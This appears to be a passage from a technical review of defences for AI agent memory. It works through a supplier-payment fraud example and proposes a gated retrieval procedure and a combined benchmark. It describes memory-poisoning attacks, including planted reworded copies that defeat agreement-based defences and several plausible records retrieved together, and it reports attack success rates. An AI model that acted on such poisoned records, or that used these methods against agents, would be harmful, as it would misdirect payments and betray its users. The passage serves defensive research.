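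Applying ordered gates before ranking suits limits that relevance should never override. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this approach with access permissions. Ordinary retrieval put forbidden records into 82% of 100,000 contexts. Checking permission before ranking kept them out of all 200,000 contexts tested. It also retrieved more of the evidence the user was allowed to see, presumably because forbidden records no longer took up places. Filtering after the search worked equally well when the search fetched 20 records, because there were only eight forbidden records and they could never fill the list.

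*CALM* (2026) and *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) also apply pass-or-fail tests before ranking records by score. For example, *DreamBench-SWE* rejects records that are superseded, expired or outside the current code repository. Its results can't show whether these tests prevent harm, because no version of the system retrieved harmful memories and the comparison with similarity search was never run.

The third architecture ranks records first and leaves its checks until the agent is about to act. By then the exact payment and the cost of a mistake are known. Doubtful records also remain available for harmless tasks. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a user's confirmation covers only one action, like Louck's single-use authorisation. The system identifies that action by a digital fingerprint of the complete tool call.

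A late check can't restore a record that the search missed, and it may not protect answers that lead to no action. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that MemLineage, which checks sensitive actions, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-terra's answers only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Automatic repair can also reverse a legitimate change. Ouyang and Hou let MemLineage replace an unauthorised value with an authorised one and retry the action. If Halden really had moved, this could change 9902 back to 4417 and pay the old account.

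SAFE-Mem gives each claim a kind, from description up to permission, and an authority that depends on the channel it came through. The lower of the two determines what the claim can be used for. For example, a web page can support an answer about what the page contains, but not one about what the user prefers. The system removes unsuitable claims before ranking, marks contradictions among the results, and checks identifiers such as account numbers again when the agent calls a tool.

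On GPT-5.6-terra, attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.6%, while recall of things users had asked the agent to remember rose from 75.9% to 86.3%. A version of Louck's design that withheld everything derived from outside content stopped about as many attacks, but its recall was only 9.6%. SAFE-Mem's gates did lower accuracy on LoCoMo's ordinary conversations, from 64.9% to 61.3%.

When Li and colleagues labelled unsuitable claims as descriptions instead of withholding them, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. The design doesn't check whether a claim is true. It gives tool outputs no more authority than emails, so without a separate tier for the supplier register it would treat C and D alike.

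### An ordered procedure

The following procedure uses gates for limits, a weighted score for preferences and a check before the action. Here k is the number of places for ordinary records, and policies don't count towards it.

```
PREPARE(request, action, date, k)

1. Load every policy in force that covers the action.
   Settle conflicts between policies by authority.

2. Fetch the 50 records most similar to the request, plus every
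   value filed under the same subject and attribute.
   Remove records this user or agent may not read.

3. Group the records by origin.
   Keep one record per group and list the others as copies.

4. For each newer record that gives a different current value:
     if its tier is at least as high as the older record's,
         mark the older record superseded and set it aside
     otherwise, mark the newer record pending.

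5. Bar low-tier records from supplying values for the action.
   Give them at most one place if better records exist.

6. Find the best-supported value.
   Reserve one place for the strongest record that disputes it.

7. Fill the other places by relevance, recency and importance.

8. Label each record with its source, date, status and copies.

9. Before acting, ask for confirmation if a policy requires it
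   or if acting now has a higher expected cost than asking.
```

The developer needs to set different limits for different actions. *Agentic AI Memory Architecture That Doesn't Lie* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, calls these settings a retrieval contract. For each major type of action, the contract lists the evidence required, how old it may be, which source takes precedence when sources conflict and what to do if evidence is missing. A contract for paying suppliers might require the current policy and a register entry checked that day.

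### Fixed code and model judgement

Code can do most of this work if the system saves the necessary details when it writes each record.

| Step | Fixed code | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies | Look up rules by action and authority | Interpret vague rules |
| 2. Fetch | Search, look up keys, check permissions | None beyond the embedding model |
| 3. Origins | Group by saved identifier | Suggest unlogged copies |
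| 4. Supersession | Compare dates, tiers and values | Extract the subject, attribute and value from free text |
| 5. Trust caps | All of it | None |
| 6. Dissent | Find different values under one key | Find contradictions in free text |
| 7–8. Ranking and labels | All of it | None, unless a model rates importance |
| 9. Confirmation | Check rules and costs, block the tool | Write the request |

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested a similar division of work, separating evidence extraction from "policy execution". By "policy" they mean a rule for choosing an answer, such as "take the newest version", rather than an organisation's rules about what an agent may do.

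In the main test, GPT-4o-mini received numbered facts in which a higher number meant a newer version. All three methods below received the same ten search results for each question. The longest collections held about 262,000 tokens.

| Method | Average accuracy | Longest collections |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model extracts matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
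| Model extracts matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from splitting the task, and using code to make the choice added only 2 points. The direct method also used a different prompt, output format and randomness setting, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. Code also always gives the same answer for the same list of facts, which an auditor can check.

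Extraction can still make mistakes that code can't repair later. In an informal look at about 30 errors, roughly half involved the wrong subject or a misread relation. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, the split method with code got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of those questions needed a yes or no, or asked about an earlier state, so returning the newest value was the wrong rule. It would also be wrong for Halden, where the newest value is the unconfirmed 9902.

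### The Halden case with a false and a true email

On 10 June the assistant has a €12,000 Halden invoice to pay, and k is 3. Suppose the system has recognised that the web page quotes the email, and that 30% of similar past emails were genuine. The records are the same whether the email is true or false, so the procedure gives the same result either way.

| Step | Result on 10 June |
|---|---|
| 1. Policies | A loaded separately |
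| 2. Fetch | B, C, D, E, F |
| 3. Origins | B, C, D, with E and F listed as copies of D |
| 4. Supersession | B and C stay current, D is pending |
| 5. Trust caps | B and C may supply an account number, D may not |
| 6. Dissent | D gets the reserved place |
| 7–8. Ranking and labels | C, B, D, each with its source and date |
| 9. Confirmation | Finance must phone before 9902 can count |

At a 30% chance that Halden has moved, paying 4417 has an expected cost of €30, against €20 for a call. The assistant therefore holds the payment and writes:

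> Halden's €12,000 invoice is on hold. The register and a user's note give account 4417, but an unverified June email gives 9902. Could you phone Halden on the number already in our files and tell me which account is current?

If the email is false, finance learns that nothing has changed and saves a new record, G, confirming 4417. The system withdraws D, E and F, and the assistant replies, "Finance has confirmed 4417, so I've paid Halden there." If the email is true, finance records 9902 in G, which replaces B and C. The assistant replies, "Finance has confirmed the move, so I've paid Halden at 9902."

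The runs now differ when the next invoice arrives in July, even if nobody has updated the register.

| Step | After a false email | After a true email |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies | A | A |
| 2. Fetch | B, C, G | B, C, D, E, F, G |
| 3. Origins | B, C, G | B, C, D, G |
| 4. Supersession | B, C, G | D, G |
| 5. Trust caps | All three may supply 4417 | Only G may supply 9902 |
| 6. Dissent | None | None |
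| 7–8. Ranking and labels | G, C, B | G, D |
| 9. Confirmation | Not needed again | Not needed again |
| Assistant's message | "I've paid Halden at 4417, which finance confirmed in June." | "I've paid Halden at 9902, which finance confirmed in June." |

### Removing one constraint at a time

| Removed | If the email is false | If the email is true |
|---|---|---|
| Governing policies | The assistant may accept a reply to the email as confirmation and pay the fraudster | The same mistake happens to give the right account |
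| Broad fetch | Only D, E and F arrive, so the assistant has no account it may pay | The same, and finance never sees the old number |
| Grouping by origin | Three copies make 9902 look better supported | The right number gains support for a bad reason |
| Supersession | No harm in this case | In July, 4417 still competes with the confirmed 9902 |
| Trust tiers | The newer email retires 4417 | The assistant pays the right account without a check |
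| Place for dissent, with k = 2 | The assistant pays 4417, correctly | It pays 4417 and sees no sign of a change |
| Labels | The model can't tell an email from the register | The same |
| Confirmation | Paying 4417 is right | Paying 4417 is wrong |

Removing trust tiers also weakens the administrator's rule on changed accounts. Once the email has replaced 4417 with 9902, the model receives only 9902 and may not detect the change. Code that compares the number with finance's last confirmed account would still block the payment.

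Several of the constraints overlap, so removing one may do no visible harm until another fails. In MAP-Graph's tests on 2,700 synthetic tasks, removing the permission filter raised task success from 95% to 96% but let every attempted unauthorised read succeed, up from none. The check before each action still prevented most misuse of those records, but it couldn't undo the reads. Removing that check raised the share of impermissible actions from 1.5% to 27%, and removing trust scores raised it to 8.6%. These were single runs with one small model, but they suggest that developers should log every step, because a task can succeed even when a constraint has failed.

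### Interactions between constraints

The system can mishandle a recent correction from a low-tier source in two ways, depending on the order of its steps. If supersession ignores tiers, the Halden email removes 4417 before the system applies the trust cap. If the system discards low-tier records before checking for conflicting evidence, it loses the correction even when it is true. Marking the email as pending avoids both problems, because the system can then raise a question about the correction without changing its answer.

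A diverse set can still consist entirely of weak sources. Suppose five unrelated websites all give 9902. They pass the test for separate origins, but nobody has verified any of them. Their agreement may justify a phone call, but the trust cap should still prevent the assistant from paying based on it. A rule that favours varied records could even help an attacker. *MemPoison* (2026) includes attacks that often work only when the search returns several individually plausible records together, which such a rule could make more likely.

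Defences based on agreement are vulnerable to repeated copies of an attack. When Li and colleagues planted three reworded copies of each attack on GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard let 36.0% succeed, rising to 68.1% with five copies. With SAFE-Mem, the success rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%, because SAFE-Mem doesn't give a claim more authority when it has more copies.

A newer rule from a lower authority must be handled differently from a newer fact. If the purchasing manager writes in June that an email is enough to change a supplier's account, step 4 must not retire the finance administrator's January rule. Policies therefore go through step 1 only, which ranks them by authority before date.

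The assistant also has to respect permissions when it searches for opposing records. If the strongest one is in a confidential legal file, the assistant can't quote it to a buyer. It can refer the dispute to someone who is allowed to read the file, as long as the referral doesn't reveal the file's contents.

### A combined test set

Existing benchmarks cover parts of what a combined policy needs. Dash and colleagues' MPBench, as Li and colleagues used it, includes 2,999 harmless cases alongside its attacks, and 249 of the harmless cases contain an explicit request to remember something. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows a poisoned memory from storage through later harm to repair. Yang and colleagues run the agent for several sessions after it reads the poisoned text. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) pairs authorised claims with unauthorised ones, so a system can't score well by forgetting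 both.

*Utility Under Attack* comes closest to a combined test, because it adds both attacks and honest untrusted records to a benchmark that already contains ordinary questions and updated facts. Running its four tests with mixed trust labels cost only $11.22 in model fees. The paper doesn't test whether an agent recognises an honest dispute or accepts a true correction that contradicts a trusted record.

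A combined set could start with 200 invented memory stores and make five versions of each, for 1,000 cases.

| Version | Halden example | Correct behaviour | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The June email is a fraud | Never pay 9902 | Share of attacks that cause a wrong payment |
| Staleness | The register updates 4417 to 9902 and finance has confirmed it | Pay 9902 | Share of answers using the old value |
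| Honest conflict | Two clerks read different numbers on one contract | Show both and ask | Share of conflicts reported correctly |
| True correction | The June email is genuine | Check, then pay 9902 | Share accepted, and the time taken |
| Ordinary use | Every record gives 4417 | Pay without asking | Share completed without a needless question |

The test should pair an attack with a true correction that has exactly the same stored text, so that only a simulated phone call can tell them apart. Each call should carry a penalty. An agent that always trusts the email would fail the attacks, and one that always ignores it would fail the corrections, so an agent has to call and check to pass both. Other cases should include copies, late arrivals, conflicting rules and an attacker who knows how the defence works.

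The blog post on retrieval contracts recommends scoring each stage as well as the answer. In this test, that would mean checking whether the system retrieved the required evidence, rejected stale records, and applied the right rule to each conflict, and whether the agent asked when something was missing. The test should also log every forbidden read, even if the agent never uses what it read.

Results for the five versions should stay separate, since an average could hide fraudulent payments behind good results on easy, ordinary tasks. Even if a system makes no wrong payments in 200 independent attack cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of cases. To show a rate below 0.1%, a company would have to run about 3,000 such cases without a failure.
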